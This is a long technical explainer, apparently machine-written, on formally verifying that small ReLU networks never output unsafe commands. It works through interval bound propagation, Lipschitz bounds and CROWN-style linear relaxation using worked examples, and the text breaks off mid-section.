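# Proving from a neural network's weights that it never outputs an unsafe action

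## What exactly is being proved?

Neural network verification is the field of computer science concerned with proving mathematical statements about trained neural networks. Usually the statement is that no input within a given range makes the network produce an output its designers have ruled out as unsafe. The proof is based on the network's weights, the numbers set by training, and covers every input in the range, whereas a test checks only one input at a time. Such proofs matter most when a small network controls a physical machine and even one bad command in a million may be unacceptable.

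### The network as a formula

In a feedforward network, numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer is a row of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called its bias. The total is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron applies an activation function to it and passes the result on. Most work on verification assumes this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive pre-activation unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For a whole layer, the pre-activations are z = Wa + b, where a is the list of incoming values, W the table of weights and b the list of biases, and the layer's output is ReLU(z). The last layer often leaves out the ReLU so that outputs can be negative.

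Once training is over, the weights and biases are constants and the network is a fixed function f from inputs to outputs. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, observes that each neuron adds only a constant-size set of linear equations and inequalities to a logical description of the network. The length of an exact description of a ReLU network is therefore proportional to the network's size, but reasoning with that description is hard.

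A network with two hidden neurons will serve as the running example. A small vehicle has two sensors, whose readings x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1. The network computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

and y is the turn command. For the readings x1 = −0.5 and x2 = 0.8 the pre-activations are 0.3 and −1.3, so h1 is 0.3, h2 is 0 and the command is 0.3. Any y above 2.5 is forbidden. Can the network ever produce one?

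This network is small enough that one line of algebra gives the answer. A sum of two maxima is the largest of the possible sums, so y = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1). With both readings between −1 and 1, none of these four expressions exceeds 2, and y reaches 2 whenever x1 = 1. The maximum is therefore 2, and the network is safe. Each neuron added to the layer doubles the number of expressions, so this method is useless for large networks. Later sections try to prove that y stays below 2.5 without finding the maximum, using methods that also work on larger networks.

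### The statement to prove

Write X for the admissible set, the inputs for which the guarantee is meant to hold, and U for the unsafe region, the outputs that must never occur. The claim is then:

for every x in X, f(x) is not in U.

In the example, X is the square of all pairs of readings between −1 and 1, and U is the set of commands above 2.5. X is usually a box like this one, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, though other linear inequalities can cut corners off it.

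The literature states the same claim in several ways. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) specifies the permitted outputs instead of the forbidden ones; the claim is then that f maps every x in X to a permitted output. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) uses the reachable set, which contains every output that f produces from X. The network is safe if and only if this set and U do not overlap. Verification programs mostly search for a counterexample, an x in X with f(x) in U, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains. The property holds exactly when no counterexample exists.

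Because of this reversal, "unsatisfiable" is the good verdict, which confuses newcomers. At the field's annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the specification file describes a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that no counterexample exists.

### From an action to inequalities

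Someone has to translate an instruction like "do not crash" into numerical conditions on the network's inputs and outputs before a verifier can check it. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) gives the usual pattern for an autonomous vehicle, in which the input condition describes a dangerous situation, such as a nearby obstacle, and the output condition describes the action to avoid in that situation.

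Unsafe outputs are simple to define when the network outputs a continuous command. Dutta, Jha and colleagues mention a car's throttle driven past its rated limits and a robotic arm that locks in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*. If the command y must stay between l and h, it is unsafe when y < l or y > h, and a verifier can check the two cases separately.

A choice among actions takes one more step. The network then has one output per action, a score, and a fixed rule picks the winner. In an image classifier the largest score wins. In the prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined in *Reluplex* (2017), the smallest does. Suppose that the smallest score wins and that a vehicle can go straight, left or right, with scores y1, y2 and y3. There is an obstacle on the left, so the network must never choose left. Left wins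 when

y2 ≤ y1 and y2 ≤ y3,

and U is the set of outputs for which both inequalities hold. They are linear, so they fit the same machinery as the network's own layers. Writing ≤ instead of < also counts a tie as unsafe, which errs on the careful side.

Now suppose the vehicle must turn right, which is a stricter requirement. The network violates it if y1 ≤ y3 or y2 ≤ y3, so the verifier has to rule out both everywhere in X. Each comparison depends on the sign of a difference, y1 − y3 or y2 − y3. These differences are weighted sums of outputs, so one can add each to the network as an extra neuron. A method that can bound a single command can therefore also verify which action the network chooses. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) states its safety properties as margins like these, which must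 stay above zero.

Proving that the network never chooses left is slightly more awkward than proving that it always chooses right. At every input in X, some other action must score lower than left, but it need not be the same action everywhere. The proof is complete if straight scores lower than left throughout X. If straight does so in only part of X and right does so in the rest, the verifier has to find how X divides.

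The encoding also treats all violations as equally unsafe. If the limit is 2.5, a command of 2.51 counts the same as a command of 25. *Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* objects to this and starts by asking whether some violations are marginal enough to tolerate while others are severe.

### Local robustness

The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness, which doesn't specify a particular bad action. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it makes the same decision for every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. This is a case of the general problem where X is a small box around x and U is the set of outputs that give a decision different from the one at x. Researchers study it because of adversarial inputs, such as images with slight changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier change its answer.

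To illustrate the definition, suppose the two-neuron vehicle swerves whenever its command y exceeds 1. At the readings (0.4, 0), the command is 0.8, so the vehicle does not swerve. The decision is robust for δ = 0.05, because the largest command within that distance is 0.9. It is not robust for δ = 0.15, because the first reading can rise to 0.55, which raises the command to 1.1 and makes the vehicle swerve.

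Local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one chosen input, and proving it shows that the decision is constant there but not that it is correct. Katz and colleagues also define a global version, which places two copies of the network side by side and requires that any two inputs within δ of each other produce nearly equal outputs. They could prove this only for small networks, because doubling the network and no longer restricting the inputs to a small box made the problem much harder.

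### Why testing cannot settle it

A single run can refute a safety claim, but successful runs can establish it only if they cover every input. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) derives this asymmetry from mathematical logic and traces its practical form to computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

Because a computer stores only finitely many numbers, X is finite in practice, but it is still too large to test every input. The standard 32-bit format has about 2.1 billion values between −1 and 1. The toy vehicle's two sensors therefore give about 4.5 × 10^18 pairs, which would take more than 140 years to test at a billion per second. Five inputs give more than 10^46 combinations.

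Nor can one simply test a fine selection and trust the gaps, because a ReLU network can confine a violation to a very small place. Three neurons are enough. For one input x between −1 and 1, the expression

s · [ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − w) + ReLU(x − a − 2w)]

is zero everywhere except between a and a + 2w, where it climbs to s·w and falls back. With w = 0.00001 and s = 1,000,000 the peak has height 10, and the output exceeds 2.5 only on a stretch 0.000015 wide. A thousand random tests would miss that stretch more than 99 times in 100.

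That spike is artificial, but trained networks can have the same defect. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a collection of 26 networks trained to go wrong at 206 chosen inputs and to behave well at most others, so that the usual automated attacks, which follow the network's slopes towards a violation, do not find the bad inputs. The collection shows that a failed attack does not prove a network safe. It cannot show how common such hidden failures are in ordinary networks, because its makers planted them deliberately.

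Random testing can give a statistical guarantee. If 1.5 million independent random tests all pass, one can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about two inputs in a million fail, provided that inputs in service follow the same distribution as the tests. This condition fails if an adversary chooses the inputs. The guarantee is enough for many products, but Katz and colleagues judged it insufficient for collision avoidance, where earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters.

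*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* proves that, for computer programs in general, any computable rule for when to stop testing will pass infinitely many unsafe programs. Feedforward ReLU networks are easier to verify because they have no loops and are piecewise linear. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that when the conditions on inputs and outputs are also piecewise linear, a verifier can solve the problem exactly.

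### What a verdict means

A verifier takes f, X and U and returns "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". It is sound if it never answers "safe" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always correctly answers "safe" or "unsafe". A complete verifier in this sense is also sound, but a sound one can be incomplete and even useless, such as a program that always answers "unknown".

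Many practical verifiers give up completeness for speed, because the exact problem is NP-hard and every known exact method can take time exponential in the number of neurons. They replace the network with a simpler approximation whose possible outputs include all of the network's. If the approximation avoids U, so does the network. Otherwise, the verifier may have found only a spurious counterexample, an input that violates the property in the approximation but not in the real network, so a result of "unknown" is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

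An "unsafe" verdict is easy to check by running the network on the counterexample. A "safe" verdict has no such quick check, and a wrong one is the more serious mistake. The competition's rules reflect both facts. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct answer earned 10 points, an unknown earned none and a wrong answer lost 150. When two programs gave different verdicts, the one that had answered "unsafe" had to produce a counterexample, which the organisers then ran through the network.

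A correct "safe" verdict covers only the X and U that someone specified. If a faulty sensor in the example reports x1 = 1.4 while x2 = 0, the command is 2.8, which exceeds the limit of 2.5. The proof is still valid because that input lies outside X. Similarly, Katz and colleagues defined another aircraft as "directly ahead" if it was between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away at a bearing within 0.06 radians, so that theorem does not cover an aircraft at 1,490 feet. The choice of U matters just as much. A network that always outputs zero satisfies y ≤ 2.5 but never steers around an obstacle.

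### Origins

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) describes what Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella say was the first formal verification of a trained network. Their network used three hidden neurons to predict one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from its six joint angles. The safe range was 0.35 metres either side of the centre. The network's typical error on unseen examples was satisfactory, at 2.4 centimetres, but for one set of joint angles it predicted 0.484 metres where the true value was 0.17. Their program enclosed the neurons' smooth activation curve in boxes, used a logic solver to search for a violation, and shrank the boxes whenever the real network did not produce the violation it found. The tightest range it could prove was 0.575 metres either side, about 64% wider than the one they wanted. A proof applies only to one fixed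 set of weights. Retraining on the troublesome inputs could narrow the provable range, but Pulina and Tacchella warned that it could also destroy a guarantee that held before.

The method did not scale, and Katz and colleagues put its limit at about 20 hidden neurons. Around 2017 several groups built exact methods for ReLU networks, whose functions are made of straight pieces and so don't need to be approximated with boxes. *Reluplex* extended a classical algorithm for linear inequalities to handle ReLUs directly, and proved properties of networks with 300 of them. Rüdiger Ehlers combined a linear solver with a logic solver, and others wrote the network as an optimisation problem with one yes-or-no variable per ReLU. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) soon brought these approaches into a common framework.

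## How can the weights alone bound the output?

The least computationally demanding way to prove a network safe is to calculate a limit that its output can never exceed and check that this limit is outside the unsafe region. One method calculates the range of possible values for each neuron in turn, through to the output. Another bounds how fast the output can change as the input changes. Both take a fraction of a second on a small network, but both can greatly overestimate the true maximum.

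### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation starts from the range of each input and works out a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. For example, if a neuron computes z = 3·a1 − 2·a2 + 1, with a1 between 0 and 1 and a2 between 0 and 2, then z is at most 4 (when a1 = 1 and a2 = 0) and at least −3 (when a1 = 0 and a2 = 2). *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for a whole layer, in which the upper limit is found by multiplying each positive weight by an upper limit and each negative weight by a lower one.

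Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use an equivalent form that needs half as many matrix multiplications. Describe a box by its centre c, the midpoint of each range, and its radius r, half the width of each range. A layer Wx + b turns this box into a new one with

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. ReLU then applies to the lower and the upper limit separately. The neuron above has centre 0.5 and radius 3.5, which again gives the range from −3 to 4, and ReLU turns this into 0 to 4.

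The method is sound, at least in exact arithmetic, and the proof is short. Suppose that the values a entering a layer lie in the box, so that a = c + d, where no entry of d is larger in size than the matching entry of r. Then

Wa + b = (Wc + b) + Wd,

and no entry of Wd is larger in size than the matching entry of |W|r, since each product w·d is at most |w|·r. The pre-activations therefore lie in the new box. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output lies between the ReLUs of the two limits. The inputs start inside their box, and every layer keeps the values inside the next one, so the network's output lies inside the last.

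Gowal and colleagues put the cost at about two ordinary runs of the network, however many inputs the box contains.

In the running example, both sensor readings have centre 0 and radius 1. Both hidden neurons have pre-activations between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2. Their sum y lies between 0 and 4. The network is safe because the true maximum of y is 2 and the limit is 2.5, but interval bound propagation does not prove it because its upper bound of 4 exceeds the limit.

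A simple way to tighten the bounds is to merge the last layer with the safety condition. Suppose one action has the score h1 + h2, another has the score h1, and safety depends on the difference. If h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2, the scores range from 0 to 4 and from 0 to 2, so bounding them separately leaves the difference anywhere between −2 and 4. Subtracting the formulas first leaves h2, which lies between 0 and 2. Gowal and colleagues used this method and found a small but consistent gain.

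### Why the intervals are too wide

For y to reach 4, h1 and h2 would both have to equal 2. But h1 can equal 2 only when x2 = 1, and h2 only when x2 = −1. No input satisfies both conditions, but the calculation keeps only a range for each neuron and doesn't record that both depend on the same x2.

Specialists call this the dependency problem. Wang, Pei and colleagues illustrate it in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* with a small steering network whose output must stay below 20. Its hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, where x is the distance to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and y is the angle of approach, between 1 and 5. The output is the first minus the second. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 22, but the output equals x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16.

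Smaller boxes give tighter bounds. Cutting the running example's square into four strips, each 0.5 wide in x2, lowers the limit on y to exactly 2.5 in every strip, which is just enough to prove safety. This takes four calculations instead of one, and the number of pieces multiplies with every further input that needs cutting.

The error grows with depth. Applying the example's first layer twice, without the ReLUs, gives the sum and difference of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, which are 2·x1 and 2·x2. Their true ranges run from −2 to 2, but the intervals run from −2 to 2 after the first pass and from −4 to 4 after the second. Each further pair of layers doubles the overestimate, so after 20 layers the intervals are about 1,000 times too wide.

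*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives exact formulas for networks without activation functions. If the layers have weight matrices W1 to WL and the input has radius r, the true output radius is |WL···W1|r, while interval bounds give |WL|···|W1|r. The interval radius can be larger because taking absolute values before multiplying the matrices prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling.

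For two such layers, the intervals are exact only if, for each input and output, the products of the weights along the paths between them all have the same sign or are zero. In the running example, the two paths from x1 to y both have the product 1, but those from x2 have 1 and −1, so x2 alone makes the intervals inexact. If no weight is zero and the combined matrix has 100 rows and 100 columns, only 199 of its 10,000 signs can be chosen freely under this condition.

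Mao and colleagues measure the loss of precision with a ratio they call tightness, which is the true width of the output range divided by the interval width. Tightness is 0.5 in the running example. For two layers of random weights with 500 neurons between them, it is about 0.056, so the interval is about 18 times as wide as the true range. For four layers of that size, it is at most about 0.003. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not improve tightness, because both widths change by the same factor.

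Training alone does not remove the problem. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 for a four-layer network trained in the usual way to resist adversarial inputs. Training the same network on its interval bounds raised tightness to 0.80 but lowered accuracy from 81% to 63%. The tightness figures are for changes to individual images that are too small to switch any ReLU on or off. Over a large box, neurons that switch add further error.

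### Bounding the rate of change

The other cheap method needs one run of the network and one number. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′, where ‖·‖ measures length. For a single output it follows that f(x) ≤ f(c) + L·‖x − c‖, where c can be any input, such as the centre of the admissible set. Any number above the true constant gives a valid, looser bound.

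The product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. If two lists of values a and a′ enter a layer with weight matrix W, the pre-activations differ by W(a − a′), because the biases cancel. The spectral norm of W is the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector, so this difference is at most that many times as long as a − a′. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so it can't lengthen the difference further.

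In the running example, the first layer turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), whose squared length is 2·x1² + 2·x2², so it lengthens every vector by a factor of exactly √2. The output layer adds h1 and h2, and its norm is also √2. The product of the two norms is 2, so the output changes by at most twice the distance the input moves. At the centre of the square y = 0, and the corners are √2 away, so y is at most 2√2, or about 2.83. This is better than the bound of 4 from intervals but still above 2.5.

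The constant 2 is already exact, so the problem is the shape of the region. A bound based on ordinary distance covers the whole disc through the square's corners, including points outside the admissible set such as (1.41, 0), where y is about 2.83.

One can also measure distance by the largest change in any single input. The points within distance 1 of the centre then form exactly the square. The matching norm of a layer is its largest row sum, where a row sum adds the absolute values of one neuron's weights. This norm is 2 for each layer, so the product of the norms is 4, which gives y ≤ 4. The product is twice the true Lipschitz constant for this distance, which is 2 and would prove that y ≤ 2.

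Row-sum norms never give a tighter bound than intervals, because intervals add up the absolute weights separately for each neuron, while row-sum norms apply the largest row sum to every neuron. Spectral norms sometimes give a tighter bound than intervals, as the example shows, but they can also give a much looser one. Suppose a network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small image, and outputs ReLU(x1), ignoring the rest. If every input lies between −1 and 1, intervals give the exact maximum of 1. The spectral norm is also 1, but the corners of the box are √784 = 28 away from the centre, so the norm bound is 1 × 28 = 28. A verifier can compute both bounds and keep the smaller one.

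Norm bounds are better suited to local robustness, where the distances are small. The vehicle in Section 1 swerves if y exceeds 1, and at the readings (0.4, 0) y is 0.8, so it would have to rise by more than 0.2. With the constant 2, y can change by at most twice the length of the change in the readings, so no change shorter than 0.1 can make the vehicle swerve. Changing both readings by 0.05 is therefore safe, since that change has length of about 0.07.

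The product of the norms is often useless on larger networks. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which it was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10^20. One cause is neurons that never switch on. If y = ReLU(1000·x) and z = ReLU(−1000·y), then z is always zero, yet the product of the norms is a million. Intervals give the exact answer here, because the interval for y contains no negative numbers.

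Another cause is arbitrary scaling. In the running example, multiplying the weights entering h1 by 10 and dividing the weight leaving it by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes, but it raises the product of the norms from 2 to about 14.2. Kuang and colleagues searched for the scaling that makes this product smallest, and in 31 seconds lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 on a three-layer network trained to read handwritten digits.

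### Tighter constants

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) shows that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so most researchers look for better upper bounds. The best-known method is LipSDP, from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Unlike the norm product, LipSDP uses the fact that the change in a ReLU's output always lies between zero and the change in its input.

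A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows the gain. Let f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x). The product of the norms is √13 · √2, about 5.1. Now let the input change by t, and let p and q be the resulting changes in the two ReLUs, so that f changes by p − q. Multiplying out confirms that

9t² − (p − q)² = (3t − p − q)² + q² + 2p(3t − p) + 3q(2t − q).

The first two terms on the right are squares, and the other two cannot be negative because p lies between 0 and 3t and q between 0 and 2t. So (p − q)² ≤ 9t², and the Lipschitz constant is at most 3.

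The identity holds because of the multipliers 2 and 3 in front of the last two terms. LipSDP searches for one such multiplier per neuron, choosing those that prove the smallest constant. With the weights fixed, this search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices that standard software can solve without getting stuck in a poor local solution. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, gives the version for other activation functions, which requires only that their slope stay between two known numbers.

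The true Lipschitz constant of this f is 1, since f(x) = x for positive x and zero otherwise. LipSDP cannot find this value because its inequalities don't include the biases. If the second neuron were ReLU(2x − 2), it would stay at zero until x = 1, and the slope of f between 0 and 1 would be 3. A method that ignores biases must give a bound that also covers this case. Kuang and colleagues prove that the resulting overestimate can grow in proportion to the number of neurons in a layer and then compound with depth.

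LipSDP is also slow on large networks. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes several faster variants but concludes that they still scale much worse than the norm product. Xu (2024), in *ECLipsE*, replaces LipSDP's single large problem with a chain of small ones, one per layer, and reports speed-ups of up to several thousand times on deeper networks. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. The same paper describes a reformulation, EP-LipSDP, that keeps the original bound unchanged. On the digit network above, ECLipsE reached a bound of 17.88 in just under five minutes. Kuang and colleagues point out that rescaling alone achieved more than half of that improvement in about a tenth of the time.

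All these constants hold for every possible input, but a safety proof needs a constant only for the admissible inputs. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) computes the constant exactly over a given region for small networks. As networks got wider in its experiments on one artificial dataset, the true constant rose only slightly, while the errors of the fast estimates kept growing.

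### Networks with a built-in limit

A designer who can still choose the weights can also keep the network's Lipschitz constant at or below 1, most simply by holding every layer's norm at 1 or less. Proving a bound over a region of inputs then takes only one run of the network, at the region's centre. If the output there is 1.2 and every admissible input lies within 1 of the centre, the output never exceeds 2.2.

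The same limit restricts what the network can do, since an output that must swing from 0 to 2 needs inputs at least 2 apart. Much work has therefore gone into making networks use the full limit. LipSDP's condition is easy to optimise when the weights are fixed, as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes, but training changes the weights. Some methods repeatedly move the weights back to values that satisfy the condition. Others, such as Sandwich, build the layers from freely adjustable numbers so that the condition always holds.

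Kuang and colleagues argue that the plain norm product is worth reconsidering. They replace each ReLU with a pair of functions, cosine and sine, whose combined rate of change is the same everywhere, so no neuron can go dead. When trained under a limit on the norm product, their classifiers reached a lower training objective than Sandwich and three other specialised designs at most of the limits they tested. This helps people who are designing a network for verification, but not those who have to verify an existing ReLU network.

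### What intervals can represent exactly

Interval bounds depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. For x between 0 and 1, they give the range −1 to 2 for a network that computes x as 2x − x, but the correct range, 0 to 1, for one that passes x through unchanged. Perhaps every function has some network for which the interval bounds are exact.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that intervals cannot fully verify even some simple classification tasks, whichever ReLU network is used. Their example has three data points. The output must be positive at 0 and negative at −2 and 2, and it may change sign only halfway between them, at −1 and 1. For a ReLU network of any size or shape, there is at least one range around a data point, stopping short of halfway, where intervals fail to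 prove the correct sign.

The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes 1 − |x|, shows how interval bounds can be too loose. For x between −a and a, its true minimum is 1 − a, which is positive when a is below 1. The interval calculation includes the impossible case where both ReLUs equal a, so it gives a minimum of 1 − 2a and proves the output positive only when a is below 0.5.

Other networks do better, but none succeeds for every a below 1. The output changes sign at −1 and at 1, so it must be zero at both. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two different inputs, some range strictly between those inputs produces an interval containing that output. They prove this by checking each operation used to build a network, such as copying a value, adding two values or applying ReLU. Some range inside −1 to 1 therefore produces an interval containing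 0, even though the true output there is always positive.

A theorem from a year earlier seems to contradict this. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended a result that Maximilian Baader and colleagues had proved for ReLU. For any continuous function on a bounded box and any error δ above zero, there is a network whose interval bounds on every smaller box inside differ from the function's true range by at most δ.

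The two theorems are compatible because, in the second, the error δ is fixed before the network is chosen. For 1 − |x| and δ = 0.01, there is a network on which intervals prove the sign for every a below 0.99. Between 0.99 and 1, the true minimum is less than 0.01, so an error of 0.01 can make the computed lower bound negative. A smaller δ requires a different network, and no single network works for every a below 1.

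A gap that can be made as small as desired hardly matters to an engineer, but with a single hidden layer the gap is large. Mirman and colleagues place data points 2 apart, with alternating signs, and ask for a proof that a network classifies correctly only within a distance α of each. Intervals cannot prove this for any network with one hidden layer once there are 2/α + 5 points (rounded up) or more. At α = 0.5, half the distance to the midpoint between neighboring points, the limit is reached at nine points. Networks with one hidden layer can classify any number of such points correctly within α of each, even when intervals cannot prove it.

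The limit does not apply to some functions. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that intervals can be exact for any function of one input that is made of finitely many straight pieces and never switches between rising and falling. They build the function as a sum of ramps that all rise or all fall. Every ramp then reaches its maximum at the same end of the input range, so adding the separate maxima gives the true maximum of the sum.

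Interval bounds can also be exact on a computer, because it stores only finitely many numbers. One of these is the largest below 1, so the margin in the three-point example cannot shrink forever. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any function rounded to such numbers, some network has interval bounds equal to the rounded function's true minimum and maximum on every box between −1 and 1.

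These results guarantee that a suitable network exists, but not that anyone can find it. The construction of Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues grows exponentially with the size of the function's domain, and they prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no efficient construction exists. The problem remains difficult even if we start with a robust network and only want an equivalent one whose robustness we can prove using intervals.

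## How do linear bounds tighten the result, and why do they stay inexact?

Linear relaxation keeps some of the dependence on the inputs that interval bounds lose. It encloses every ReLU between two straight lines, which lets a verifier bound the whole network by linear functions of its inputs. In the example, this lowers the bound on y from 4 to 3. The true maximum is 2, but the proof still fails because 3 is above the limit of 2.5, and choosing better lines can't fix this.

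### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, ReLU passes z on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, the output is always zero. ReLU is linear in both cases, so only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For negative z, this holds because the right-hand side is never negative. For positive z, after multiplying both sides by u − l, the right-hand side exceeds the left by u(z − l) − z(u − l) = −l(u − z), which is also never negative. Every other valid upper line lies on or above this one throughout the range, so there is no reason to use another.

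The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

αz ≤ ReLU(z).

No choice of α is best everywhere, because the line with α = 0 is exact for negative z and the line with α = 1 is exact for positive z.

In the running example both pre-activations lie between −2 and 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. This gives

h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1

h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1

and therefore y ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The two x2 terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. For the lower limit, using the same slope α for both neurons gives y ≥ 2α·x1. With α = 0 this is the exact minimum, 0. With α = 1 it is −2, which is worse than the interval bound of 0.

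The lines also tighten the bound in an example from the previous section. For x between −a and a, intervals give 1 − 2a as the lower bound on 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The upper lines for the two ReLUs are (x + a)/2 and (−x + a)/2, which add up to a, so the linear lower bound is 1 − a, the true minimum.

### Substituting backwards

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which extends this calculation to networks of any depth. Baader and colleagues note that DeepPoly, which another group published soon afterwards, is mathematically identical to CROWN.

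The calculation begins at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. To find an upper bound, the verifier replaces each value by its upper line if its weight is positive and by its lower line if its weight is negative, since subtracting something smaller leaves a larger result. The expression now contains the layer's pre-activations, which are weighted sums of the values one layer earlier. The verifier substitutes those sums, collects terms and repeats the procedure until only the network's inputs remain. This expression is linear, so the verifier can maximize it over the input box by setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative.

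Collecting terms before taking the maximum makes the bound tighter. In the steering network from the previous section, both hidden neurons are always positive, so substitution turns the output into (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y and gives the exact range instead of the 0 to 22 that intervals gave. Boetius and colleagues point out that the method adds no error when every layer is linear.

To see the rule about signs at work, suppose that a further neuron in the running example has the pre-activation h1 − h2. Its upper bound uses the upper line for h1 and the lower line for h2:

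h1 − h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 − α(x1 − x2).

With α = 0, the right-hand side is at most 2, which is the true maximum of h1 − h2. With α = 1, it reaches 3 at x1 = −1 and x2 = 1, where h1 − h2 is actually 0. The choice of slope for a lower line can therefore loosen an upper bound, as LeCates and Wu (2026) explain in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*.

This requires l and u for every neuron. The verifier finds them by working forward from the earliest layers, treating each neuron as if it were the output and substituting backwards from it. For m layers of n neurons each, the total computation grows in proportion to m²n³. LeCates and Wu's program, Luna, saves work by calculating intervals first. It then substitutes backwards only from layers that contain unstable neurons, and skips the first layer, where intervals are already exact.

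Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. On a seven-layer image classifier with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN proved robustness up to distances 26% larger on average. When distance was measured as the largest change to any one pixel, CROWN took about 17 seconds per image and Fast-Lin took about 9. On a network with more than 10,000 neurons, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core.

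CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as the S-shaped sigmoid. Where the curve bends downwards, a tangent lies above it and a line joining the ends of the range lies below it. Where the curve bends upwards, the tangent lies below and the joining line above. If the range includes both parts, each line passes through one end of the range and touches the curve on the other side of zero. This extra work increased the running time by only about 20%.

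### Choosing the slopes

CROWN chooses each slope α to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is (α·l² + (1 − α)·u²)/2. This area changes linearly with α, so its minimum is always at α = 0 or α = 1. CROWN uses α = 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and α = 0 otherwise.

The rule sets each neuron's slope separately, so the resulting bound on the network's output can be loose. In the running example, u and |l| are equal, so CROWN sets both slopes to 1 and gets a loose lower bound of −2.

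Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, instead let a program adjust the slopes to improve the final bound. The method is now known as α-CROWN. In the running example, slopes α1 and α2 give

y ≥ (α1 + α2)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2,

and the minimum of the right-hand side over the square is −2 times the larger slope. Lowering the larger slope raises the bound, so small repeated improvements lead to slopes of 0 and the exact minimum. Large networks have thousands of slopes, and α-CROWN adjusts them all together by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step search that trains networks. The search might miss the best slopes, but every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time without losing soundness.

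A linear program provides a benchmark for the result. Such a program maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and standard software can solve it exactly. Rüdiger Ehlers used three inequalities for each unstable neuron:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

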